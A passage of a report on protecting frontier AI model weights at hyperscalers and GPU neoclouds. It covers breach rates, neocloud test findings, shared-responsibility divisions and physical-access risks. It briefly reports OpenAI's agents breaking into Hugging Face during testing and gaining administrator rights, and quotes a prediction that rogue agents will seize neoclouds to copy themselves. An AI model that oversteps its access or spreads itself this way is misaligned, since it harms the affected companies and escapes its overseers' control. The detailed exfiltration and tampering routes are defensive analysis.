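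### Which of these routes lead to weights

There is no public evidence that anyone stole a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. Whether an attacker could have done so depends on what else the theft would have required.

| Case | Route to a developer's weights | What else the attacker would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | Staff mailboxes, and other applications that trusted the key | A working password in a mailbox, or weights behind one of those applications |
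| Microsoft corporate email | Secrets the developer had sent to Microsoft | A secret that still worked and opened the weight storage |
| Entra ID flaw | Administrator rights over the developer's Azure account | Weights in Azure that an administrator could unlock |
| Oracle login servers | Old user names and scrambled passwords | A password that the attacker could unscramble and that still worked elsewhere |
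| Capital One | A server with too much access to storage | A similar mistake by the developer |

The Entra ID flaw offered by far the most direct route. An attacker who knew of it would not have needed to enter a data centre, bribe anyone or break the developer's software. This matters to large Azure customers such as Anthropic, although Anthropic has not published how it stores weights there. A developer can block this route by keeping the decryption key for its weights where its cloud administrator account cannot reach it.

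Intruders went undetected for about a month in the signing-key case, seven weeks in Microsoft's corporate email, and one to two months at Oracle if CybelAngel is right. Periods this long weaken the protection that the large size of model weights gives. Copying two terabytes in 30 days requires a steady rate of only about 6 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. A developer that relies on noticing the transfer needs to watch for slow leaks as well as sudden bursts.

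### A rough yearly rate of compromise

These cases allow a crude estimate of how often a large provider suffers a serious compromise of its control plane. The Board compared the login systems of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Counting these four providers over the five years from 2021 to 2025 gives 20 provider-years. The number of cases depends on what counts as a serious compromise.

| What counts as a compromise | Cases | Yearly rate per provider | 95% interval |
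|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker demonstrably controls customers' machines through the provider | 0 | 0% | 0 to 18% |
| An attacker uses a stolen provider key that works across many customers | 1 | 5% | 0.1 to 28% |
| An attacker steals any credentials that work, or might work, on customers' systems | 3 | 15% | 3 to 44% |

The middle row contains only the signing-key theft. The bottom row adds the intrusion into Microsoft's email and the Oracle breach. Neither row includes the Entra ID flaw, because Microsoft found no abuse of it. Both also exclude practices that could let attackers in but have led to no known intrusion, such as Microsoft's use of "digital escorts" to supervise engineers abroad.

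The intervals assume that compromises occur independently and at a constant rate *r*, so the chance of seeing none in 20 provider-years is e^(−20*r*). At a true rate of 18 per cent a year, there would still be about a one in forty chance of seeing no compromises, so zero cases can't rule that rate out.

The middle row is the best match for a serious control-plane compromise, but the match is imperfect because the only known use of the stolen key was to read email. Its figure of 5 per cent a year implies a 39 per cent chance of at least one compromise over ten years, which is about how long Anthropic's agreement with Amazon has left to run. Over the same period, the full interval implies a chance of anywhere from 1 to 94 per cent. A developer should therefore plan for a compromise during a long contract, but should not use the 5 per cent figure to price the contract.

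Some failures are missing from the count. The Board found that cloud providers do not always publish flaws they can fix without customers doing anything. Discovery also depends on luck, since the middle row might still be zero if the State Department had not bought better logs. Compromises from 2024 and 2025 may still be discovered, and a full survey could add more cases because the count includes only well-known ones.

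The record also makes large providers look worse than they are compared with smaller ones. Intelligence services attack Microsoft because governments keep their email there, and researchers such as Mollema study its systems because a flaw in them affects so many people. A small provider may have no published failures because fewer people have looked for them. The choice of period also matters. Starting in 2009 would include Operation Aurora, a campaign that investigators link to Storm-0558 and that targeted Google and more than two dozen other companies, but it would also add as many as 48 provider-years.

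The pooled rate also hides differences between providers. Microsoft accounts for the only case in the middle row. Amazon and Google have none there, but their ten provider-years are compatible with any rate up to 37 per cent, so the count alone cannot show that they are safer. The Board's comparison of login systems is better evidence that they are, although Oracle's experience is a reason for caution. A year after the Board cited OCI as an example of good design, a hacker got into older Oracle servers outside OCI. A developer should ask which older systems can still give access to its account, as well as how the newest ones work.

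The figure does not measure the chance of losing weights, because an attacker who controls part of a provider still has to want them, find them and unlock them. Storm-0558, for example, could have opened almost any mailbox on the service but chose particular ones, including those of people who worked on relations with China. The figure also leaves out the risk from a provider's own staff, because none of the counted cases involved a known insider.

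### Whether a developer would do better on its own site

A developer that leaves a hyperscaler still needs someone to run its login system, store its keys and read its logs, so the fair comparison is between the hyperscaler and the developer doing those jobs itself. There is no public count of compromises at developer-run sites to compare with the 20 provider-years. A developer that loses only its own weights may have no customers to notify, so the theft might never become public.

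A developer that ran its own site would avoid some risks. No other customer would share its control plane, and a stolen provider key would not open its machines. It could retire old accounts without waiting for thousands of other customers to stop using them. But many companies that own their servers still rent their email and staff login systems. A developer with its own cluster and a Microsoft login system would still have been exposed to the Entra ID flaw wherever it used those logins to control access to weights.

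Detection is the harder problem for a smaller organisation. The State Department's team drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access when it designed the alerts that caught Storm-0558. The Board heard that few organisations analysed mailbox-access logs in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. AI developers miss things too. Anthropic learned that contractors were misusing its models only because an outsider told it. A developer running its own site could still make mistakes like Capital One's, and it would have more layers to misconfigure.

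A developer that rents faces two yearly risks of weight theft, one from failures at the provider and one from its own mistakes. When the risks are small, renting is safer if the sum of these two is less than the yearly risk of theft when the developer runs everything itself. Suppose a provider has a 5 per cent chance of a serious compromise each year and one in ten such compromises leads to theft of the weights, a fraction invented for illustration. The provider then adds a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, so moving to its own site helps the developer only if the extra work raises its own risk by less than half a percentage point.

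A developer with a large, experienced security team might manage that, but one hiring its first data centre staff probably would not, at least for the first few years. The latter can reduce *h* more cheaply by staying with the provider and ensuring that no single provider login, key or administrator account gives access to the weights.

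## Judging the security of a GPU neocloud

Neoclouds have nothing like the long public record of failures at the hyperscalers, so a developer has to judge them by how they are built, by a few incidents at smaller companies and by one research firm's tests.

Neoclouds are young and growing fast. CoreWeave, the largest, dates from 2017, and Nebius and IREN turned to cloud computing more recently. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs NBIS vs IREN*, IREN has gone from about 3 megawatts of self-built AI cloud capacity to a planned 480 megawatts in 2026. A young company has fewer forgotten accounts and obsolete servers like those that let intruders into Microsoft and Oracle, but it has also had less time to find its own mistakes.

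Many neoclouds rent at least some of their buildings. CoreWeave's roughly 51 facilities include colocation space. Almost all of Fluidstack's customer deployments involve another company's data centre, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Fluidstack*. Fluidstack's customers therefore depend on a landlord with whom they may have no contract.

Neoclouds also share more of their technology with each other than hyperscalers do. Amazon and Microsoft have their own systems for keeping customers apart on bare metal, while neoclouds rely more on NVIDIA's network cards and on open-source software such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. A flaw in one of these products can expose many neoclouds at once, although hyperscalers use some of the same software.

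Security staffing is harder to compare because companies rarely publish headcounts, but indirect signs suggest it is thinner at neoclouds. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) found that only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked new security notices automatically. They knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders who report flaws, while Microsoft and Google offer six-figure rewards.

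Frontier developers usually rent bare metal and, according to Nanos and colleagues, generally limit the operator to read-only access. Bare metal keeps other customers off the developer's servers. It also gives each customer full administrator rights on the hardware, so the provider has to protect its network and firmware (the software built into devices) from its customers. Oracle, which rents out bare metal, calls this "notoriously difficult" on InfiniBand, a fast type of network that connects AI chips.

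### Sutskever's warning and the breaches of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote that "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity". Asianet Newsable quotes him as predicting that the next AI agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves. In the quoted remarks, he names no company and cites no tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator rights over several of its clusters. Sutskever was worried about stolen computing power, but an agent that controlled a provider's machines might also reach customers' model weights.

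CoreWeave said its security covered identity and access management, containers, encryption and network controls. Nebius added security and compliance controls and partnered with the security company CrowdStrike. Almost any cloud company could give a similar list, and it wouldn't show whether the controls are set up correctly.

Several breaches followed within weeks, mostly at platforms for building and running software. On 30 October the cloud security company Wiz counted at least nine AI developer platforms that had had security incidents that month, including Fireworks AI, Lightning AI and Northflank. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that the attackers were looking for stored credentials, especially those that gave access to AI models. In two cases Wiz described, attackers used stolen credentials for Amazon's model service to make about 2.5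 million requests, worth around $100,000 at list prices.

An intruder had access to Brev, NVIDIA's own developer platform, between 4 and 20 October, and may have obtained SSH keys that Brev uses to log in to customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It did not say how the intruder got in or whether anyone had reached customers' data.

On 17 November, someone with stolen login details entered Rackspace Spot, a service that auctioned cheap computing capacity. The intruder could read any password or key that affected customers had stored in their clusters. Rackspace learned of the intrusion from a customer a day later. It then decided to close the service and gave customers until 8 December to leave, as TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* reports.

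These breaches are weak evidence about the security of companies that rent whole clusters to frontier developers. A developer platform serves many small customers and often stores their keys for convenience, whereas a frontier developer on bare metal shares no servers and can run its own login system. Both kinds of company are still vulnerable to theft of the keys they hold. Nanos and colleagues tested a cluster on which a single key held by the provider gave full administrator rights on every machine. Anyone who stole that key, as may have happened with the keys at Brev, could read any weights on the cluster. A developer can prevent this by removing the provider's key when it takes over the machines.

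### What ClusterMAX measures

ClusterMAX, a rating system run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is the main public source of independent tests. *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists security as one of ten criteria, along with others such as storage, reliability and price. SemiAnalysis combines its own tests with documents and customer interviews, then ranks providers against one another in five tiers: Platinum, Gold, Silver, Bronze and Underperforming. A provider can be in the lowest tier because it lacks basic security certificates or because it offers only old chips.

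A high tier is therefore weak evidence of good security. In the first round, in March 2025, SemiAnalysis put Nebius and Crusoe in Gold, Amazon in Silver and Google in Bronze, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* (2025). Few security specialists would conclude from this that Nebius guarded weights better than Google. SemiAnalysis called the industry's bar "very low", so a provider could beat its peers without having good security. In its 2026 tests, SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft's cloud, which it rated Gold, used an NVIDIA driver older than the minimum version SemiAnalysis considered safe.

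SemiAnalysis also has clients. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that no client's payments depend on the ratings. In one recorded case, a provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a finding that other customers' machines were visible on the network. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

### What the 2026 tests found

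The individual findings are more useful than the tiers. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth. It used publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and help from AI models. The worst results came from ordinary mistakes that made each other worse.

At one provider, customers shared machines, the software was more than two years out of date, and a management service on each machine was reachable from the internet. In an afternoon, testers built a demonstration that used these faults to run their code inside a second customer account, which they also owned. One of the real customers on the same system sold access to AI models to the public. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms the main faults. vCluster has an interest in blaming the set-up, because it makes the software,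 which the provider had set up against vCluster's instructions, and sells the recommended alternative.

A second provider gave each customer a monitoring dashboard that was supposed to show only that customer's machines. The access key behind the dashboard could read the records of every customer, including banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records included chip use and project names. They contained no weights, but a thief could use them to learn which customers were busy and where to look.

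On another cluster, the provider had not finished separating its customers on the InfiniBand network. The testers could list 532 machine names and connection points, including some that belonged to other customers, but did not probe further.

None of this required the skill of an intelligence service. A developer that kept weights on the first provider's shared system could not reasonably claim to meet even SL2, the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels.

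The tests are a limited guide to the whole industry. SemiAnalysis does not name the providers behind the worst findings or say how many of the 25 had each fault, so readers cannot calculate failure rates. Some faults may also be specific to the test clusters. One provider said it left out a network key because it was rushing to hand over the machines, but this explanation is not very reassuring because neoclouds also rush to deliver machines to paying customers. By publication, every provider had either confirmed a fix in writing or passed a repeat check.

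### The container flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit

A container packages a program with the files it needs, but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets containers use the machine's GPUs. In 2024 and 2025 Wiz reported serious flaws in the toolkit that could let a malicious container take control of the machine it runs on. NVIDIA's fix for the first, CVE-2024-0132, was incomplete, and the remaining flaw is listed as CVE-2025-23359. Wiz named another, CVE-2025-23266, "NVIDIAScape".

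NVIDIA fixed the NVIDIAScape vulnerability in 2025, yet Nanos and colleagues could still use it at multiple providers in 2026. Their test program escaped from its container and gained full rights on the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so it may still have protected other customers.

The flaw is most dangerous where only containers separate customers. If a developer rents a whole server, code that escapes a container reaches only that server. That could still matter if the developer runs untrusted code there, such as when testing AI agents. For most frontier developers, though, an unpatched toolkit is mainly a sign that the provider is slow to fix publicly known problems.

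### Public evidence on five neoclouds

SemiAnalysis and a few customers have published something about each of the neoclouds that frontier developers are most likely to consider.

| Neocloud | Independent evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum in all three ClusterMAX rounds; a favourable review of its security design | The review describes most controls without reporting attempts to defeat them |
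| Nebius | Gold in March 2025; chosen by the data company Databricks after an evaluation | Nebius announced the choice without giving test results |
| Crusoe | Gold in March 2025 | The tier covers ten criteria and says little about security alone |
| Fluidstack | Gold in late 2025; quick repairs after SemiAnalysis found the NVIDIAScape flaw | Fluidstack had not found the flaw itself |
| Lambda | Silver in March 2025 | The detailed account of its security comes from Lambda |

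CoreWeave has the strongest public case for its security. *CoreWeave*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, called it the only neocloud with "a hyperscaler mentality". The company rents whole machines and restarts them from a clean state before another customer can use them, and its staff need the customer's approval for privileged access. Some customers complained that its security rules were too restrictive. CoreWeave announced its third Platinum rating on 23 September 2026, but the findings it quoted were about reliability and performance, not security. Its older service, CoreWeave Classic, had put several customers on one Kubernetes cluster, so a developer should check which of a provider's products a good review covers.

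In November, Databricks co-founder Patrick Wendell wrote that he had spoken to "top" neoclouds that lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. He had found only one whose safeguards looked strong enough to consider for his customers' work. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reports his remark alongside Nebius's announcement that Databricks had chosen it, but does not identify Nebius as that neocloud. The announcement concerned AI research, which may need less protection than customers' data.

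### What to ask, and in what order

A developer should start with the questions it can test on a trial cluster, then move to those that depend on documents and interviews. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, provides a useful minimum for the first three questions.

1. **Tenant isolation.** The developer should ask which machines, networks, storage and management software it would share, and what separates customers at each point. NVIDIA requires hard separation of computing, networks and data. A developer that rents every server in a hall may still share network equipment or management software with others. It should get written permission to check, from inside the trial cluster, whether it can see anything that belongs to someone else. The answer is weak if the provider relies only on containers or firewall rules, or refuses the test.

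2. **Wiping machines between customers.** Reinstalling the operating system isn't enough. Many servers contain a BlueField card, an NVIDIA network card with its own processor and operating system, and changes made on the card survive a reinstallation of the server. By default, the card trusts the server's administrator, who on bare metal is the customer. NVIDIA requires providers to erase the drives cryptographically (by destroying the keys that make their contents readable), clear memory and reset the startup firmware. The developer should ask for a wiping record for each machine, both when it arrives and when it leaves. "We reformat the disks" is a weak answer. So is having no plan for wiping machines if the company closes. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 80 per cent of independent neoclouds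 will cease operations by the end of the decade.

3. **Management-network separation.** Each server has a small built-in computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), through which staff can restart or reconfigure it remotely. NVIDIA requires a restricted network for BMCs that staff can enter only through a protected gateway. CoreWeave also blocks the links between a server's operating system and its BMC, and prevents one BMC from contacting another. A provider has a weak answer if customers can reach the shared management network, or if it relies on strong BMC passwords to protect it.

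4. **Patch times.** The developer should choose three recent NVIDIA security notices and ask when the provider fixed the first and last affected machine for each. In late 2025 Fluidstack repaired the NVIDIAScape flaw within minutes on one test cluster and in under an hour on another, but only after SemiAnalysis had pointed it out. It was not then in NVIDIA's programme for giving providers early warning of flaws. A fixed monthly cycle is weak, particularly if the provider makes no exception for urgent flaws. On bare metal the developer usually patches the operating system itself, so the question should focus on firmware, switches and the provider's management software.

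5. **Security staffing.** Useful questions are how many people work on security full time, who is on duty at night, and who can disconnect an intruder without waiting for a manager. The developer should also ask how the provider discovered its last serious incident, since Rackspace had to hear of its own from a customer. A provider that answers with a list of security products, or names a partner such as CrowdStrike, has not said who reads the alerts. It is also a bad sign if the marketing team handles reports of security flaws.

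6. **Landlord control.** The developer should ask who owns each building, who employs the technicians, and whether the neocloud can refuse the landlord entry to the hall. According to SemiAnalysis's 2025 review, all of CoreWeave's data centre technicians are its own employees. Lambda says that data centre providers with a specific need can enter the space that houses its equipment. It also offers a locked cage in which the customer controls the badges and cameras, but the customer has to ask before Lambda installs the hardware. Anthropic signed with Lambda before Lambda had secured a lease, so it should settle this point before construction is far along. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) says that the company checks its landlords by reviewing their SOC 2 reports, a type of compliance report. If that is all a neocloud can offer, the answer is weak, because such a report may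 not show who can enter a particular customer's hall. Landlords can also disrupt a neocloud's plans. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS* reports that Nebius fell behind at a New Jersey site after its operator, DataOne, withdrew temporary power sooner than expected.

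## Dividing security duties between developer and provider

A provider can answer all six questions well and still leave a job undone because it assumes the developer is doing it. Cloud companies try to prevent such gaps by publishing a shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between the provider and the customer.

Each side is usually responsible for securing what it controls. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the customer responsible for anything within its "absolute control", such as its software and data, while CoreWeave looks after the buildings, machines and networks. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which covers companies that run clouds on its chips, divides duties among three parties. The operator secures everything from the building up to the software that schedules work, the tenant secures its own applications, and the tenant's users have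 duties such as managing logins.

### How the line moves

In a managed service, the provider handles most of the security. Nscale's *Shared Responsibility Model* covers services in which customers use or adapt models that Nscale runs. Nscale secures the base model's weights, the serving software, the GPUs and the building. The customer is responsible for its prompts, access tokens, application code and legal compliance. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) warns that duties vary widely even between services of the same type, so a customer has to study the terms of each one it uses.

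A customer who rents a virtual machine is responsible for security from the operating system up. At Nebius, this includes customers who rent a whole eight-GPU server. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, their work runs inside virtual machines on a Kubernetes cluster, which Nebius manages from a second cluster that only Nebius can access.

Customers usually install the operating system on bare-metal servers themselves, but on CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes service, which runs on bare metal, CoreWeave supplies the operating system image and drivers and runs the Kubernetes control plane. The customer decides when to install a new image and which driver version to use, but CoreWeave moves machines to a newer version once the old one reaches the end of its life. If a customer changes a component that CoreWeave manages, CoreWeave's software changes it back.

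Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes a colocation customer responsible for most of the computing stack. Equinix tells customers to use firewalls, intrusion detection, encryption and key management where their obligations require them, and makes customers responsible for removing their own data.

Published responsibility models are often vaguest about the layers in between. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* has a column headed "Shared" for these layers, but names an owner for each component. Nscale publishes no division for its computing, network and storage products, which matter most to a developer renting a cluster, and tells customers to ask its helpdesk. Anthropic has agreed to rent from Nscale, and their contract presumably divides these duties, but outsiders can't check it.

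### The open endpoint on Modal

A provider can meet its security duties even when a customer fails to meet their own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, they launched the attack from machines at Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code in isolated environments called sandboxes.

The security hole was in an application that one of Modal's customers had built to compile and run code. The customer had put it at a public internet address with no login, so anyone who found the address could run a program there. Modal says the agent's code stayed inside that customer's container and affected no other customer's work. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes a Modal executive, Bubna, as saying the platform "was not compromised in any way".

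Modal had an obvious interest in saying so, but Hugging Face came to agree. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face updated its account of the attack, which had named Modal, to say that Modal's infrastructure was sound and that the agent had used an "unsecured, user-hosted public endpoint".

Modal says it never leaves sandboxes open to anonymous traffic by default, and it offers customers login checks, network limits and monitoring. It recommends that customers also restrict what their applications can contact on the internet. Such a restriction might have protected Hugging Face, but Modal's isolation could not have, because it only protects customers on Modal's platform from each other's code.

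The same mistake on a training cluster would be worse for the developer. The attacker's code would already be inside the developer's account, so the barriers between tenants would not keep it from the weights. The provider might notice an open endpoint, but under the usual division it has no duty to look for one.

### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, approved a general scheme for dividing such duties on 26 May 2026. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) splits an AI system into five layers:

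1. **AI business and usage** covers policy, regulation and staff training.
2. **AI information** covers data and who may use it.
3. **AI application** covers the software built around a model.
4. **AI platform** covers the computers and services that run the model.
5. **AI model provider** covers the model itself, including its training.

Companies break each layer into components and name exactly one party accountable for each component, although others may do some of the work. CoSAI gives the example of a chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data. The model's maker is accountable for the model's vulnerability to such tricks, the cloud provider for isolation between tenants, the application's developer for missing input checks, and the company using the chatbot for giving it access to the data. CoSAI expects that without this division, each of them would blame another.

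A training cluster most closely matches what CoSAI calls infrastructure as a service, in which a customer runs its own AI software on rented computers. CoSAI's summary chart is confusing because it marks all five layers as both fully the customer's responsibility and managed by the provider. A more detailed list assigns the computing hardware, storage and networking to the provider, and the operating system and everything above it to the customer. Under CoreWeave's terms, however, CoreWeave maintains the operating system image.

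For a frontier cluster, the larger problem is that CoSAI's framework treats "AI compute infrastructure" as a single component and makes the cloud provider accountable for all of it, from the building's doors to the network switches. The framework has no separate role for a landlord and does not address bare metal or colocation as distinct arrangements. It also lists "secure training infrastructure" among the model developer's duties, so the developer and provider of a rented cluster could each read it as making the other accountable for the same machines. They can still apply CoSAI's rule, but they must first divide the component into smaller ones themselves.

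CoSAI sets no penalty for an accountable party that fails, and leaves that to law and contracts. Naming an accountable party also does little to prevent theft by that party. For example, a neocloud executive could copy weights over the management network that the neocloud is accountable for. A developer therefore needs to name both the party that carries out each duty and a different party to check it.

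### What the Cloud Security Alliance's controls add

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that writes security standards for cloud computing, approaches the problem through auditing. Its AI Controls Matrix, first released in 2025, lists what a company should do to secure AI in the cloud. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, 2026). One domain covers model security (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026).

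The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) applies the same controls to companies in different roles but has auditors check different evidence. One control requires a process for fixing software flaws. Auditors of cloud providers follow CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) and check how the provider warns its customers and how long it takes to install fixes. Auditors of AI developers follow CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and check the developer's own repair tickets and patch records. Neither guide sets a maximum time for this control, so a provider that takes a month to install a fix could satisfy its auditor and still be too slow for the developer.

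Another control requires an independent assessment every year. A developer's auditor should confirm that the assessment covers the places where models are trained. On a rented cluster, those places include machines, switches and doors that belong to the provider, and the developer's auditor may have no right to inspect them. The provider has its own auditor, who may not know that this developer's cluster exists. Both companies could therefore pass without either auditor checking where their systems meet.

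CSA also asks auditors to verify that developers sign their weights and checkpoints before use. A digital signature shows whether someone has altered a file but doesn't prevent copying, so a thief could take a signed checkpoint without breaking this control.

### Three gaps that are specific to training clusters

Even a complete division of duties can leave gaps if the underlying standards assume an ordinary data centre. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared the most widely used standards with the design of frontier training sites. The standards included SOC 2, ISO 27001, several documents from the US standards body NIST and CSA's earlier control lists. The paper concluded that these standards remain useful but were not designed for AI training.

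Guo and Tomlinson (2026) also say that AI data centres lack established security standards. Their paper, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, is a NIST draft open for comment until late September. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, suppliers and staff to separate work.

The first gap is the accelerator fabric, the fast network that joins the AI chips. Security teams usually monitor traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre, or route it through an inspection device. In a training cluster, an enormous volume of traffic runs between the chips, and the Foundation found that the fabric has no points where this traffic can be inspected. Much of it also uses remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the operating system, so monitoring software on the server never handles the data.

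The second gap is the management network, which connects the BMCs (small built-in computers that can restart a server) and the systems that install firmware and control the fabric. Guo and Tomlinson note that a BMC can change a server's startup settings and load new firmware without the operating system detecting it. The Foundation recommends treating this network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive part of the site, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster. On bare metal, only the neocloud can do this.

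Checkpoint storage is the third. A training run saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure, and each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Guo and Tomlinson say that in the densest AI data centres hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour. CoreWeave tells customers to save checkpoints regularly but leaves them to protect the data in their storage, so a developer that follows this advice has more copies of its weights to protect. The Foundation recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as the systems with the highest privileges.

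Its analysis assumes a site with one owner and one tenant, where the owner can fix any of these gaps once it knows about them. On a rented cluster, the company that can fix a gap is often not the one whose weights are at risk.

### Eleven duties on one rented cluster

Suppose a developer is training an unreleased model on a single cluster. In the bare-metal version, it rents the machines from a neocloud that divides security duties as CoreWeave does. In the colocation version, it owns the machines and keeps them in a landlord's building on terms like Equinix's. The table assumes that the contract adds nothing to the usual division. The "Who acts" entries largely follow what CoreWeave and Equinix publish, while the entries on checking are a judgement about what would normally happen. "Nobody" marks work that neither the developer nor the provider has to do unless they agree on it.

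| Duty | Bare metal: who acts | Bare metal: who checks, and the evidence | Colocation: who acts | Colocation: who checks, and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door access | Neocloud or its landlord | Their auditors; SOC 2 reports | Landlord, with the developer controlling its own cage if it has one | Landlord's auditor; SOC 2 report and cage entry logs |
| Firmware updates | Neocloud | Neocloud's auditor, if the audit covers firmware; version numbers | Developer | Developer's security team; version numbers |
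| Management network | Neocloud | Neocloud's auditor, if the audit covers it; network plan | Developer | Developer's security team; settings and login records |
| Accelerator fabric | Neocloud runs it; **nobody** watches it for theft | Developer, at handover; isolation test | Developer runs it; **nobody** watches it for theft | Developer's security team; switch settings |
| Operating system and drivers | Neocloud supplies them; developer chooses when to install | Developer; version numbers | Developer | Developer's security team; version numbers |
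| Checkpoint storage | Neocloud runs it; developer sets permissions and encrypts | Developer, for its own users; access logs | Developer | Developer's security team; access logs |
| Failed drives | Neocloud removes them; **nobody** clearly has to erase them | **Nobody**; a destruction record, if one exists | Developer | Developer's security team; destruction records |
| Accounts | Neocloud runs the login platform; developer grants rights | Each company, for its own staff; two lists of accounts | Developer | Developer's security team; one list of accounts |
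| Internet-facing services | Developer | Developer's security team, if it knows about them; outside scan | Developer | Developer's security team, if it knows about them; outside scan |
| Logging | Each company, for its own layers | **Nobody** compares the records; two sets of logs | Developer for machines, landlord for doors | **Nobody** compares the records; two sets of logs |
| Incident response | Both | **Nobody** tests the two plans together; two written plans | Developer, with the landlord for the building | **Nobody** tests the two plans together; two written plans |

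Four of the eleven duties have a gap under bare metal, and three of those gaps remain under colocation. Colocation gives the developer direct control of the firmware, management network and storage, but the developer has to hire people who can run them. It also still shares the site with a provider that has its own records and emergency plan.

Firmware is less clearly assigned than the table suggests. CoreWeave's published list has separate lines for server hardware, the operating system and drivers, but none for firmware. As a general rule, CoreWeave manages everything up to and including a healthy, working machine, which makes firmware its responsibility. A developer should confirm this with the neocloud and ask whether its auditor examines firmware.

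The developer probably can't inspect the traffic between chips, but it can monitor the points where data leaves the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites could limit the speed of outgoing data. At 100 megabits per second, copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours, which would give defenders a chance to stop the transfer only if someone was monitoring it during that time. The developer and provider may also each assume that the other is responsible for these exit points. On its security page, CoreWeave lists "firewalling" and perimeter monitoring among its own duties and "network policies and firewalls" among the customer's. The developer should ask which firewall enforces the limit and who receives the alert.

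CoreWeave replaces broken hardware automatically, and the customer is responsible for the data. This leaves unclear who should deal with a failed drive that still holds part of a checkpoint. The customer can't erase the drive because it no longer responds to commands, and the technician who removes it may not know what it holds. The simplest remedy is for the developer to encrypt checkpoints before writing them to the drive and keep the key off that machine. The developer can also ask the neocloud to destroy each failed drive and record its serial number.

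Checking the provider's logs against repair tickets can reveal tampering that looks routine in both the provider's and the developer's logs. For example, someone at a neocloud could log in to a server's BMC and restart the machine with altered startup software. The neocloud's log would show a technician doing maintenance, and the developer's would show a machine that failed and came back, which happens every day in a large cluster. To detect this, the developer can receive the neocloud's management logs as they are written and automatically check that every restart matches a repair ticket. Under colocation, the developer can compare the landlord's door records with the work it ordered.

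**Incident response.** Nscale's matrix for its managed services marks incident response as "Shared", which does not settle who can disconnect a cluster during a training run. The Foundation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates any decision to contain an attack. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, for example, are due to reach roughly $100 million a day, and a night-shift engineer at either company would hesitate to stop machines that expensive on a suspicion. CoSAI recommends testing the division of duties in tabletop exercises, in which the people involved talk through an imagined attack. The developer and the provider should hold one before the weights arrive and use it to agree who can order a halt without asking the other, and who pays for the idle machines if the alarm is false.

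## Controlling physical access by operator staff, contractors and other tenants

Every hardware repair gives someone a legitimate reason to open a rack and handle the hardware. That person usually works for the landlord, the neocloud or a contractor, so an AI developer has to control routine maintenance as carefully as it guards against break-ins.

### One repair, from ticket to closed rack

Suppose a network card fails in a developer's cage at Equinix, which sells remote hands under the name Smart Hands. The developer's engineers are in another city, so they order a replacement.

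1. An engineer with ordering permission logs in to Equinix's customer portal, chooses the cage and cabinet, and describes the work. According to Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order*, the engineer can also name contacts who have no portal account. A thief with the engineer's password could order the same work and probably give their own phone number for any questions.

2. The ordering permission doubles as approval, since the published steps include no sign-off by a second person at the customer. Cologix (2023), another colocation company, checks phone requests by calling back on a number it already holds, and does not tell the caller which one. This should stop a simple impostor, but a thief who controls the customer's portal account might be able to change the number first.

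3. An Equinix technician may already be in the building. If the card's manufacturer sends someone instead, the developer opens a ticket for the visit, and guards compare the visitor's name with a government ID. Equinix's *Visiting an IBX* also describes a looser route, in which a badge holder with the right permission signs in up to five guests at a time. One bribed badge holder could bring in a whole team.

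4. A guard may escort the visitor to the cage. EdgeCore's *Badge Use Policy*, from another data centre company, makes escorts responsible for where visitors are and whether they follow security procedures. An escort with only that training may not notice a visitor swapping a second part or plugging in an extra device.

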